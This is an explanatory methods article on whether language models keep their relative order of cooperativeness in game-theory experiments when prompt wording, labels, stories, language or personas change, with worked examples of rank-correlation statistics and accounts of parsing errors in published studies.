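# Whether differences in cooperativeness between language models keep their order when the framing changes

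## What it means to call one model more cooperative than another

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in answer to a written prompt. In recent years researchers have had them play the simple games that economists and psychologists use to study cooperation among people. The researcher writes the rules into the prompt, the model answers with a choice, and the researcher repeats this many times and counts the answers. Models differ a great deal in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated in 1.5% of its choices, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5%.

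Such figures can rank two models by cooperativeness, but the ranking may depend on how the game was worded, because a model's choices often change with the wording, as people's choices do. The order of the models stays the same if a new wording shifts them all equally, but it may change if some shift more than others. To state precisely the question of whether the order survives a change of wording, we need some terms from game theory and the psychology of personality.

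### The games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the points in the version used by both Affonso and *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026).

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3 points each | Player 1 gets 0, Player 2 gets 5 |
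| **Player 1 defects** | Player 1 gets 5, Player 2 gets 0 | 1 point each |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Player 1 therefore scores higher by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for Player 2. So two players who each try to maximize their own score will both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

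Game theorists write T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5 here), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the exact values. With the standard values used here, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points each per round, less than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation.

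When the players meet only once, mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. When they play several rounds and can see earlier moves, even a selfish player can benefit from cooperating, because the other player can retaliate against a defection in the next round.

Four other games come up often in this literature. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The group earns most when everyone gives, but each member earns most by giving nothing. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the other player rather than the temptation to cheat. In Chicken, each player does best by standing firm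 while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses.

### Framing and the cooperation rate

A *framing* is everything in the prompt that can change while the players, the actions, and the payoffs stay the same. It covers the labels of the actions, the story around them, the language, the way the prompt displays the payoffs, and any added instructions.

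Pal and colleagues used a prompt with almost no framing. It describes an interaction with "another agent", names the two options L and R, gives the points for each combination in a separate sentence and asks for a single letter in reply. The words "cooperate" and "defect" do not appear. At the other extreme, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,535 high-stakes situations built on simple games. One casts the model as the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiating with a rival over autonomous weapons. Signing a verifiable limit counts as cooperation and rapid deployment as defection. The minister does best by accelerating while the rival holds back, and worst when the reverse happens. In the example printed in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

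A story of this kind keeps the order of the four payoffs but not their sizes. Cobben and colleagues checked that T > R > P > S held, but their payoffs lie anywhere between -10 and 10. A model that behaves differently in the weapons story and in the L-or-R game may therefore be responding partly to different stakes. Changing one element at a time gives a cleaner comparison. In one set of experiments, Pal and colleagues added a single sentence to their prompt, such as "Think about winning" or "Be a saint". In others, they raised the gain from defecting or told the models that the game would end after each round with a certain probability. These changes alter the game itself, so a model that reacts to them is not showing sensitivity to framing.

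A model's *cooperation rate* is the share of its choices that are cooperative in a stated game and framing. Pal and colleagues asked each of five models for its opening move 50 times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 41 times, a rate of 82%, and the other four models cooperated every time. For comparison, Affonso cites meta-analyses in which people who played the game once cooperated about 37% of the time.

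This notion is narrower than the everyday one. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), for instance, defines cooperation as any behaviour in which agents align their actions or expectations for mutual benefit, and measures it by how well a pair of models does in a game. That measure suits a study of which models work well together, but it scores the pair, and ranking individual models requires a score for each. The cooperation rate has the same problem to some extent in repeated games, because a model's later choices depend on how its partner has behaved.

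### Three kinds of consistency

Psychologists argued for some sixty years over how consistently people behave across situations. Part of the problem, according to Krahé (1992) in *Personality and Social Psychology*, was that they did not always make clear what they meant by consistency. She distinguishes several meanings, three of which apply to language models.

*Absolute* consistency means that the level of a behaviour stays the same across situations, so a dominant person is equally dominant at work, at home and among strangers. Hardly anyone has defended this as a description of people, and Krahé notes that even proponents of fixed personality traits regard it as a straw man. *Relative* consistency requires only that individuals keep their order, so someone who is more dominant than another person in one situation should also be more dominant in the next, even if both their levels change.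 *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives the example that almost everybody talks more at a party than in the queue at a vehicle licensing office, but whoever talks most at the party is likely to talk most in the queue too.

For much of the twentieth century, relative consistency was the main test of whether traits exist. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that researchers looked for a nearly constant rank order of individuals across situations, but the results discouraged them from the start because correlations between situations were typically low, though not zero.

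Mischel and Shoda were more interested in a third possibility, that a person's behaviour varies from situation to situation in a regular way. Their evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression in five recurring situations, including being teased by another child, warned by an adult and praised by an adult. The researchers then compared each child with the camp's average for each situation, to remove the situation's general effect on children. A child's differences from these averages formed a *profile*. Child 9, for example, was far more aggressive than the others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. This profile was nearly the same in two separate samples of occasions, with a correlation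 of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). Another child's profile matched less closely, at 0.49.

Individuals can have stable profiles even when their order changes between situations. Child 9 reliably stood near the top of the group in one situation and below the middle in another. A language model could likewise cooperate whenever the prompt describes a partnership and defect whenever it describes a contest. Its conduct would be perfectly regular, but it would rank above other models under the first framing and below them under the second.

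Jens Asendorpf's *Personality Stability* (2017), in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences, draws much the same distinctions for change over a lifetime, between the mean level of a trait, the rank order of individuals and the profile within a person. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to language models in *Stick to your role!*, which measured rank-order and within-individual stability in 21 models. They had each model play a series of characters, such as Gandalf, hold a short conversation about chess, jokes or grammar, and then fill in a questionnaire about personal values. Their rank order, however, is the order of the characters that a single model plays, so it shows whether the model's Gandalf still values tradition more than its other characters do when the topic changes. Asking whether one model is more cooperative than another instead treats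 each model as a person and each framing as a situation.

For models, *absolute stability* is the degree to which one model's cooperation rate stays the same when the framing changes, and *rank-order stability* is the degree to which the models keep their order.

### An example with three models

Take three imaginary models that play the same Prisoner's Dilemma under two framings. The last column repeats the second framing with one number altered.

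| Model | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Framing 2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Every rate falls by 30 points between the first column and the second, so absolute stability is poor. Anyone who expected Model A to cooperate four times in five, as it did under Framing 1, would find it cooperating only half the time under Framing 2. But the order stays the same, with A ahead of B and B ahead of C under both framings. W. W. Norton's *Personality Development* makes the same point with three children who score 20, 40 and 60 for agreeableness and, as young adults, 40, 60 and 80. Each score rises by 20 points, which leaves their order unchanged.

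In the altered column, Model C cooperates 40% of the time instead of 10%, which puts it ahead of B at 30%. This is a *rank reversal*, which means that one model scores higher under one framing and the other scores higher under another, by more than sampling noise. If each rate is based on 50 answers, B cooperated 15 times and C 20 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 answers each, the counts are 300 and 400, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

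Model C cooperated 40% of the time throughout, the only model whose rate did not change, and it overtook B because B's rate dropped. So a model can change rank even when its own rate stays the same. Krahé raised this as an objection to using rank order to test consistency in people. If two members of a group of four change dramatically and two hardly at all, the order may well change, and a researcher who looked only at the order would wrongly call all four inconsistent. The objection is sound when the aim is to describe an individual, but it has less force when the aim is to compare individuals, since someone who chose B over C for being more cooperative would have chosen wrongly for the altered framing, whichever model's rate had changed.

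Averages can also mislead by staying the same when the order changes. If the three rates had gone from 80%, 60% and 40% to 40%, 60% and 80%, the order would have reversed but the mean would still have been 60%.

### Why rank order is the weaker standard

If each model's rate is the same under both framings, the order must be the same too. The order can also stay the same when the rates change, as it does when every rate falls by 30 points. TheQrates do not have to change by equal amounts. If a framing halved every rate, 80, 60 and 40 would become 40, 30 and 20, with smaller gaps but the same order. Any change that keeps higher rates above lower ones preserves the ranking. Rank-order stability is therefore a weaker condition than absolute stability in every model, and a set of models can meet it even when all of them react strongly to wording.

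A single pair of models that reliably swaps places refutes the claim that the order never changes. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. Three models form 3 pairs, and Affonso's 25 form 300, so it would be surprising if no pair in a group that large swapped. It is more useful to measure how closely two orders agree, which researchers do with a rank correlation, a number from -1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

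Whether the order holds also depends on which models a study compares. Affonso found that Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, so slight differences in how they respond to a new prompt could reorder them. GPT-5 Nano's rate was more than 67 points below any of theirs, so its response to the prompt would have to differ greatly from theirs for it to overtake one of them. A study could get a stable order by picking models from the two ends of the scale.

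How a group of models ranks also depends on the measure of cooperation. Pal and colleagues recorded what each model did after every possible outcome of the previous round. After both players had defected, Claude Sonnet 4 always returned to cooperation, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so 28 times in 50. After the model had cooperated and the other player had defected, Claude never cooperated, and Llama did so 13 times in 50. Both always cooperated in the opening round. Claude was therefore more cooperative than Llama by the first measure, less cooperative by the second and equally cooperative by the third, although the game, the payoffs and the neutral labels were the same throughout.

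The range of framings matters just as much. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites an experiment in which even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. This change in each model's own answers does not settle whether the models' order changed, but it is reason enough not to assume that rewording is harmless. Some instructions are so strong that they leave no order to examine. When Pal and colleagues told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to defection, apart from some hesitation by GPT-5 and Llama in the opening move.

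"Claude is more cooperative than Llama" is thus too vague to test. A testable version would be that these five models keep their order when the action labels change from L and R to other neutral letters. The models would be ordered by how often they cooperate after a mutual defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 points. This claim could be true even if the order changes when the game is presented as a story.

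## Choosing models and framings, and scoring the choices

To compare how models rank in cooperativeness under different framings, a researcher needs a *crossed* design, in which every model plays under every framing. If Model A plays only with a neutral prompt and Model B only with a story, a gap between their cooperation rates could come from the models or the prompts, and the researcher can't separate the two effects afterward.

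*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each from a different developer, in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. The models played in five languages, at ten payoff sizes and with four pairings of personality instructions. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 choices. Their software produced the final data table only after every combination had all ten games, so every model's average covered the same mix of conditions.

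A smaller study can follow the same steps:

1. Choose the models and framings before seeing any results.
2. Write one base prompt. Fix the payoffs, the number of rounds, what the model knows about the game's length, and the opponent.
3. Rewrite the base prompt for each framing, changing one element at a time.
4. Send every version to every model many times, each time in a new conversation and with the same settings. These include the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), whether the model reasons before answering, and the maximum length of a reply.
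5. Turn each reply into an action by a rule written in advance, and compute the cooperation rates.

It helps to collect all the data within a short period, because developers withdraw models. When Cobben and colleagues went back to repeat some of their runs, two of their 15 models were no longer available.

The opponent is the hardest element to hold fixed. In self-play, where a model plays against a copy of itself, a forgiving model has a more forgiving partner than a vengeful model does. This does not matter in a one-shot game, because the model chooses before it sees how the other player behaves. In a repeated game, a scripted opponent follows the same rule against every model, such as cooperating first and then copying the model's previous move.

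### Five ways to reword one game

The table gives one sample change for each kind of framing, starting from this base prompt for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma: "You and another participant each choose J or F at the same time. If both choose J, each gets 3 points. If both choose F, each gets 1. If one chooses J and the other F, the one who chose J gets 0 and the other gets 5. Answer with one letter."

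| What changes | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Action labels | "You and another participant each choose Cooperate or Defect at the same time." |
| Story | "You and a neighbouring farmer share a well. Each of you decides today whether to save water (J) or use all you want (F). If both save water, each gets 3 points." |
| Payoff display | "J/J: 3, 3. J/F: 0, 5. F/J: 5, 0. F/F: 1, 1." |
| Language | "Vous et un autre participant choisissez chacun J ou F en même temps." |
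| Instructions or persona | "You are selfish." (before the base prompt) |

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a series of framing changes to the Prisoner's Dilemma with four models. Removing a hint about the game's equilibrium made no difference. When the choices were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated at or near 100% whatever the surrounding text or payoff values. When the labels were "Circle" and "Square", all four models made an erratic mixture of choices. Loaded labels can therefore push several models' cooperation rates so close to 100% that the models can hardly be ranked.

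A prompt can also swap the meanings of "cooperate" and "defect". *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the payoffs as years in prison and compares a standard prompt with a flipped one. In the flipped prompt, a prisoner who defects while the other cooperates serves 5 years, and the other goes free. Because "defect" now names the cooperative action, researchers have to score the choices by payoff rather than by name.

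Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by constants ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. This is a borderline case of framing, since the numbers change but the best choice in every situation stays the same. In standard game theory, it is the same game in different units. They point out that the theory predicts identical behaviour only if the stated payoffs are all that the player cares about.

Translating a prompt can change more than its language. The prompts that Han and colleagues reused from an earlier project describe the payoffs as penalties, and the English version sets the goal of keeping them low. The Arabic and Chinese versions also list penalties but set the goal of maximizing a reward. Han and colleagues kept this inconsistency so that their results would be comparable with the earlier work, and they treat the five languages as five different prompts rather than translations of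 one. A difference between their English and Chinese results could come from the language or from the contradictory goal.

Instructions also appear in prompts that look neutral. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) labels the two actions Blue and Yellow to reduce framing effects, but the same prompt directs the model to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points". This instruction to care only about one's own score carries a moral suggestion, even though the colours do not.

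### Why an order to be selfish is a different kind of test

A line such as "You are selfish" is an instruction about how much to cooperate. The resulting cooperation rate depends both on how cooperative the model is by default and on how closely it follows instructions. Suppose Model A cooperates 90% of the time by default and Model B 60%. If A follows the instruction strictly and B mostly ignores it, their rates might become 5% and 55%. Their order would then be reversed, perhaps only because A is more obedient.

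In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play companies racing to develop AI. In every round, each model chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe course. In some races the prompt described the company's executive at one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50.5 percentage points in GPT-5 Nano and by 98.3 in GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra had the lowest rate of seven models at the most cautious level but came within 1.3 points of the highest at the boldest, while GPT-5 Nano went from fifth place to last.

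Among 341 people who took a test of their appetite for risk before playing the same game, the results had almost no correlation (-0.015) with how often they chose the unsafe course. Pham and colleagues conclude that a persona works on a model as a strong instruction and does not reveal a stable preference for risk. That seems right, and it applies equally to instructions to be selfish.

Models also do not always follow such instructions. In Han and colleagues' games with the smallest stakes, where no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under "You are selfish" than under "You are cooperative." A study of framing should still include these instructions, but report their effects separately from those of changes in label, story or language. It should also include a control, such as the neutral sentence of the same length that Pham and colleagues used, to show whether adding any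 sentence has an effect.

### How many models

With only two models, there is a 50% chance that their order will be the same under both framings even if the two orders are unrelated. That chance falls quickly as models are added, because *n* models can be ordered in *n*! ways (*n* × (*n* - 1) × ... × 1).

| Models | Pairs | Possible orders | Chance of an identical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
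| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 1 in 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1 in 120 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 1 in 720 |

By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if its probability under chance is below 5%. With four models, even a perfect match in order meets that standard only if the researcher predicted agreement in advance. A two-sided test also counts the exact opposite order, which doubles the probability from 1 in 24 to 2 in 24, or 8.3%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had usable scores on two measures for only four models, so no pattern in the scores could have been statistically significant.

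Larger sets of models also allow for imperfect agreement. With six models, 20 of the 720 possible orders differ from the original in at most two of the 15 pairs, so a match at least that close has a 2.8% probability of occurring by chance. Adding framings also makes a chance match less likely. Three models have a 1 in 36 chance of keeping the same order across three unrelated framings, but the result still applies only to those three models.

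These probabilities assume that the models are independent, but models from the same developer may not be. They often share training data and methods, so a new prompt may shift them together. For example, six models, three from each of two developers, form 15 pairs. If one developer's models all cooperate more than the other's under both framings, nine of those pairs keep their order because of a single difference between the developers.

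The evidence that models from the same developer behave alike is uneven. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answer a test question wrongly, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer. The increase was 6.6 percentage points in a set of 349 models and 2.2 in a set of 71. The paper tested questions with correct answers, not games. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) is more relevant to framing because it ranks adjectives by how strongly each one in a prompt affects a model. The rankings for two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, while correlations between models from different developers were mostly close to zero.

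*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) compared two models from each of five families and found consistent similarity only between the two from Mistral. Without checking, a researcher cannot assume that models from the same family will behave alike or count them as separate evidence. Using one model per developer, as Han and colleagues did, avoids the problem but leaves fewer models to compare.

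### Missing answers that became defections

A model replies in text, which a program called a parser must turn into an action. If the parser finds no action, the researcher must decide what to record, and a bad decision can put a model in the wrong place in the ranking. Pechon-Elkins and Chun discovered this when they checked their published results, from 1,855 games among seven models, against the original replies.

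Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Some models reason at length, out of the user's sight, before they answer, and they often reached the limit while still reasoning. The parser then filled in a fixed move, which was defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, without marking it as a substitute. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, returned nothing in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, or 78%. Its recorded cooperation rate fell from 77% to 5% over the 15 rounds, while the models that did answer cooperated between 85% and 99.5% of the time.

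Across all seven models, the recorded cooperation rate fell from about 90% in the opening rounds to 76% in the last five. With the empty replies removed, it stayed between 89% and 95%.

The parser substituted different moves in the other games. In a bluffing game, where players announce a number that may be higher than the one they hold, it entered the lowest possible claim, which never counts as a bluff. These substitutes made up 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5 Mini's. In an auction, the parser entered the bid that game theory recommends, and it supplied 88.8% of Kimi K2's bids. Kimi K2 therefore appeared treacherous in one game, honest in another and flawless in the auction, although most of its moves came from the parser.

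Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew much of what they had first reported:

- The strategic profile of Kimi K2, including its supposed skill at timing its defections.
- A correlation of -0.95 between models' ratings for judging what a partner knows and for bluffing. On valid replies from the four remaining models it was -0.36, with a confidence interval from -0.96 to 0.85, so the data cannot show whether any relation exists.
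- The claim that bluffing settled within 4% of the rate game theory predicts. The predicted rate was itself wrong, and substitute moves had produced much of the apparent agreement.
- A division of the models into three strategic types.
- The use of the auction as a control for general strategic ability.
- A finding that rewording the bluffing game stopped models from bluffing.

The fault also distorted the scores of models that had answered every time. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rated models by wins and losses, as in chess. Easy wins over opponents that were not really playing raised these models' bluffing ratings by 43 to 176 points, and automatic defections lowered their Prisoner's Dilemma ratings by 116 to 144. When models play one another, a parsing fault in one can therefore change every model's ranking, a problem that scripted opponents prevent.

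The withdrawn finding about rewording bears most directly on rank order. Two models played the bluffing game under three descriptions of the same rules (a narrative, a formal description and a bare list of payoffs). The first release gave both models bluff rates of exactly zero under the formal and bare versions, because the analysis program looked for the moves in a part of the log that those versions left empty and reported the missing data as zero. The table shows the corrected rates for rounds in which a player held a low number.

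| Description of the game | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 8% | 59% |
| Formal | 67% | 59% |
| Bare payoffs | 65% | 58% |

Claude Haiku's rate hardly moved under the new wordings, while GPT-4o mini's rose about eightfold. The false zeros had hidden this by making the two models look identical under those wordings and equally sensitive to them. GPT-4o mini's rate was 7 to 9 points higher than Claude Haiku's under the formal and bare versions, but each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so this difference is within sampling noise (the report's own calculation). The corrected data therefore show a 51-point gap disappearing, but not a rank reversal. The wordings were also not perfectly equivalent, since only the narrative used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one.

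Parsing errors are especially harmful when they affect one framing more than another. Suppose a model cooperates in 80% of its answers under both framings, but a long story makes it reason at such length that a quarter of its replies come back empty. If the parser records these as defections, the model's cooperation rate under the story drops to 60%, below that of a model that cooperates 70% of the time under both framings. Refusals can have the same effect. Cobben and colleagues count any reply without a readable action as a failure to reach the best outcome, so a model that declined to advise a defence minister on weapons would look like a defector, even though it would have no reason to refuse a choice between L and R.

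Leaving out the empty replies is better than inventing moves for them, but the remaining moves may not be typical. The 22% of Kimi K2's Prisoner's Dilemma moves that were left come from times when it finished reasoning early. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore dropped a model from a game's ratings if fewer than half its moves were valid. A longer reply limit would have prevented most of the empty replies.

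When Han and colleagues could not read an answer, they asked again up to twice, then recorded a defection if the answer was still unreadable. They required such cases to make up no more than 2% of each collection run. At that level, the rule can affect comparisons only between models with very similar cooperation rates, provided the failures are not concentrated in one model or framing. In repeated games, even one invented move can distort the results, because the players respond to it in later rounds. For this reason, Pham and colleagues treat a whole race as contaminated after a single unreadable answer.

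### Labels and the order of the options

Even a readable answer may depend more on how the options are ordered or labelled than on the game. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if their choices differ. In one version the two options were equally good for both players. Google's Gemma 4 31B, playing the role that wins by matching, chose the option listed first in all 1,440 of its replies. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, when answering without reasoning, chose an option 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W.

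In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that always chose the first option would have a cooperation rate of 100% if cooperation was listed first and 0% if it was listed second. It could rank first in one study and last in another that used the same game. To correct for this, Foster used every combination of three letter pairs, two ways of assigning the letters to the actions and two listing orders, which gives 12 versions of each prompt. A simpler method is to draw the letters and the listing order at random for each prompt. This works well with many answers, but in a small sample cooperation may by chance be listed first more often for one model than for another.

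Balancing the versions removes the bias from the average, but the average can still mislead. Gemma chose each option exactly 50% of the time, which looks like indecision or random choice, but every choice followed the listing order. Such a model will rank in the middle for cooperation whatever its attitude to cooperation. Checking the rate for each version as well as the overall rate reveals this problem. Foster found that among models that reasoned first, listing order mattered mainly when the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option, so the problem may be smaller in games with clear incentives.

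### When the meaning of a symbol changes the result

Pham and colleagues found a stranger effect of labels in their AI race game. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step per round, while unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps and also earns more each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points but may then lose everything, and this risk rises with the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development. The researchers presented these rules through eight stories to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q.

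When the letter P stood for the safe choice, play under six of the stories differed from play in an abstract version of the game by as much as 34 percentage points, but when Q stood for the safe choice, none of these stories made any difference. If the researchers had used only one of the two codes, they would have concluded that context matters a great deal or not at all, depending on which code they used.

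They do not claim to have established the effect. They alternated the two codes between repetitions instead of running both within each repetition, so some other difference between the repetitions may have contributed. More seriously, the model failed the accompanying comprehension test. It correctly updated the state of the race only 12.5% of the time and correctly calculated the final scores 17.2% of the time. The result therefore shows that the prompt changed the model's output, but not that the model evaluated the same race differently.

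A separate, larger test of 685 answers from the same model showed more precisely where it was weak. The model recalled the rules correctly in 97.4% of cases and always found the payoff for a single round. But it reconstructed the current state of the race correctly in only 37.0% of cases and calculated an expected payoff correctly in only 16.7%. A test of the rules alone would have missed these failures.

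For a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a comprehension check can be as short as "If you choose J and the other participant chooses F, how many points do you get?" Qwen read off payoffs without error, which is a good reason to begin with one-shot games, especially if the set includes small models. Repeated games also need questions about the history and the running score. The questions should come in a separate conversation so that they don't influence play. They should also be asked under every framing, since Pham and colleagues found that rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct in 3 of 41 cases.

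If a model cannot state the payoffs correctly under one framing, the comparison has to leave it out of the rankings for both framings, because rankings of different sets of models are not comparable. Even a model that states the payoffs correctly may ignore them when it chooses.

### One player's choices or the pair's outcome

In self-play, a researcher can record how often each copy of a model cooperates, or how often both copies do. Cobben and colleagues counted the games in which the two copies together reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies must cooperate to reach that outcome.

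In a one-shot game where two copies of a model get the same prompt and each cooperates independently with probability *p*, both cooperate with probability *p*². Individual rates of 90% and 50% become joint rates of 81% and 25%. Squaring preserves the order of the models but brings low rates closer together. Rates of 10% and 20% become 1% and 4%, which are harder to tell apart in a small sample.

If the two players read different stories, the order of the models can depend on how cooperation is measured. Suppose Model A cooperates 90% of the time in one role and 50% in the other, while Model B cooperates 68% of the time in both. A has the higher average, 70% against 68%. But when each model plays a copy of itself, both players cooperate in 45% of A's games and about 46% of B's. Both rankings are valid, but a comparison of framings has to use the same measure throughout.

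A reader also can't work out the individual rates from a joint rate. In Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma stories, two copies of Gemini 3 Pro reached the best joint outcome 9% of the time. If the copies always made the same choice, each cooperated in 9% of the stories. If exactly one copy cooperated in all the other stories, the average individual rate was 54.5% (the report's own calculation). For Grok 4.1 Fast, with a joint rate of 2%, the same range is 2% to 51%. The joint rates alone therefore don't show which of the two models is more likely to cooperate.

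### How noise hides a stable order

After all these precautions, each rate still comes from a limited number of answers and contains sampling noise. Noise makes two sets of rates look less alike than they are. The effect depends on the *reliability* of each set, which is the share of the variance in the measured rates that comes from real differences between the models. Psychologists call the loss *attenuation* and calculate it as follows:

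observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability under Framing 1 × reliability under Framing 2)

Suppose the models' true cooperation rates lie around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a variance of 0.01). The sampling variance of a rate near 50% is about 0.25 divided by the number of answers. With 100 answers per model under Framing 1, it is 0.0025, and the reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. With 25 answers per model under Framing 2, the sampling variance is 0.01, as large as the real variance, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true correlation between the framings is 0.9, the expected observed correlation is about 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.57, which would make a nearly stable order look much less stable. With 400 answers per model under each framing, the expected correlation would be 0.85.

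Dividing the observed correlation between two framings by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. With only a handful of models, this estimate is very uncertain and can exceed 1, so collecting more answers is better than correcting for too few. The formula applies to ordinary correlations between cooperation rates and is a rough guide for rank correlations.

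Researchers can estimate reliability by running the same prompts again, as Cobben and colleagues did five times with part of their set. But repetition detects only errors that vary from run to run. If Kimi K2 had played the same games again under the same token limit, the parser would have filled in defections again, and the model's incorrect cooperation rate would have looked highly reliable.

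## Comparing two orderings of the same models

Once every model has a cooperation rate under each framing, we can measure how closely the orderings agree. In this invented example, four models play under three framings.

| Model | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Framing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 80% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| D | 30% | 40% | 10% |

### Rho, tau and W

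*Spearman's rho* replaces each rate with a rank. Under Framing 1 the ranks of A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Under Framing 2, B comes first and A second, while C and D share third and fourth place, so each gets 3.5. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models,

rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² - 1))

The differences here are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 2.5, so the shortcut formula gives a rho of 0.75. That formula is exact only when there are no ties. Because these ranks include a tie, rho is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks, which is 0.74.

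*Kendall's tau* is based on pairs of models instead. A pair is concordant if the same model is more cooperative under both framings and discordant if the order reverses. The simplest version subtracts the number of discordant pairs from the number of concordant pairs and divides by the total number of pairs. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version to check whether different prompt templates rank methods of generating text in the same order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.7 means that 85% of pairs keep their order.

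Ties spoil this version, because a tied pair adds to the total without counting as concordant or discordant. *Tau-b* corrects for them:

tau-b = (P - Q) / √((P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U))

P is the number of concordant pairs and Q the number of discordant pairs. T counts the pairs that tie only in the first ordering, and U those that tie only in the second. Between Framings 1 and 2, A and B swap places, C and D tie under Framing 2, and the other four pairs keep their order. Tau-b is therefore (4 - 1) / √(5 × 6) = 0.55. Tau-b is usually closer to zero than rho on the same data, so a rho from one study is not directly comparable with a tau-b from another. Rho gives extra weight to models that move many places because it squares the differences in rank.

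*Kendall's W* compares the orderings from three or more framings. It adds up each model's ranks over all *m* framings and measures how much these sums vary. The sums are nearly equal if the framings disagree, but vary widely if they agree, because one model then gets all the low ranks and another all the high ones.

W = 12 × S / (*m*² × (*n*³ - *n*))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. In the example, the rank sums are 4, 6, 8.5 and 11.5, so S is 31.5 and W is 0.70. Correcting for the tie raises W to 0.72.

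W runs from 0 to 1, but a middling value can mean little agreement. Without ties, the average rho between all pairs of framings equals (*m*W - 1) / (*m* - 1), so the 0.72 in the example corresponds to an average rho of just under 0.6. Unrelated orderings give a W of about 1/*m*. With two framings, a W of 0.5 therefore means no agreement, and a W of 0 means exactly opposite orders. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), which uses W to compare rankings of models across test settings, equates a W of 0 with essentially random rankings. That is nearly right when there are many rankings but wrong when there are only a few.

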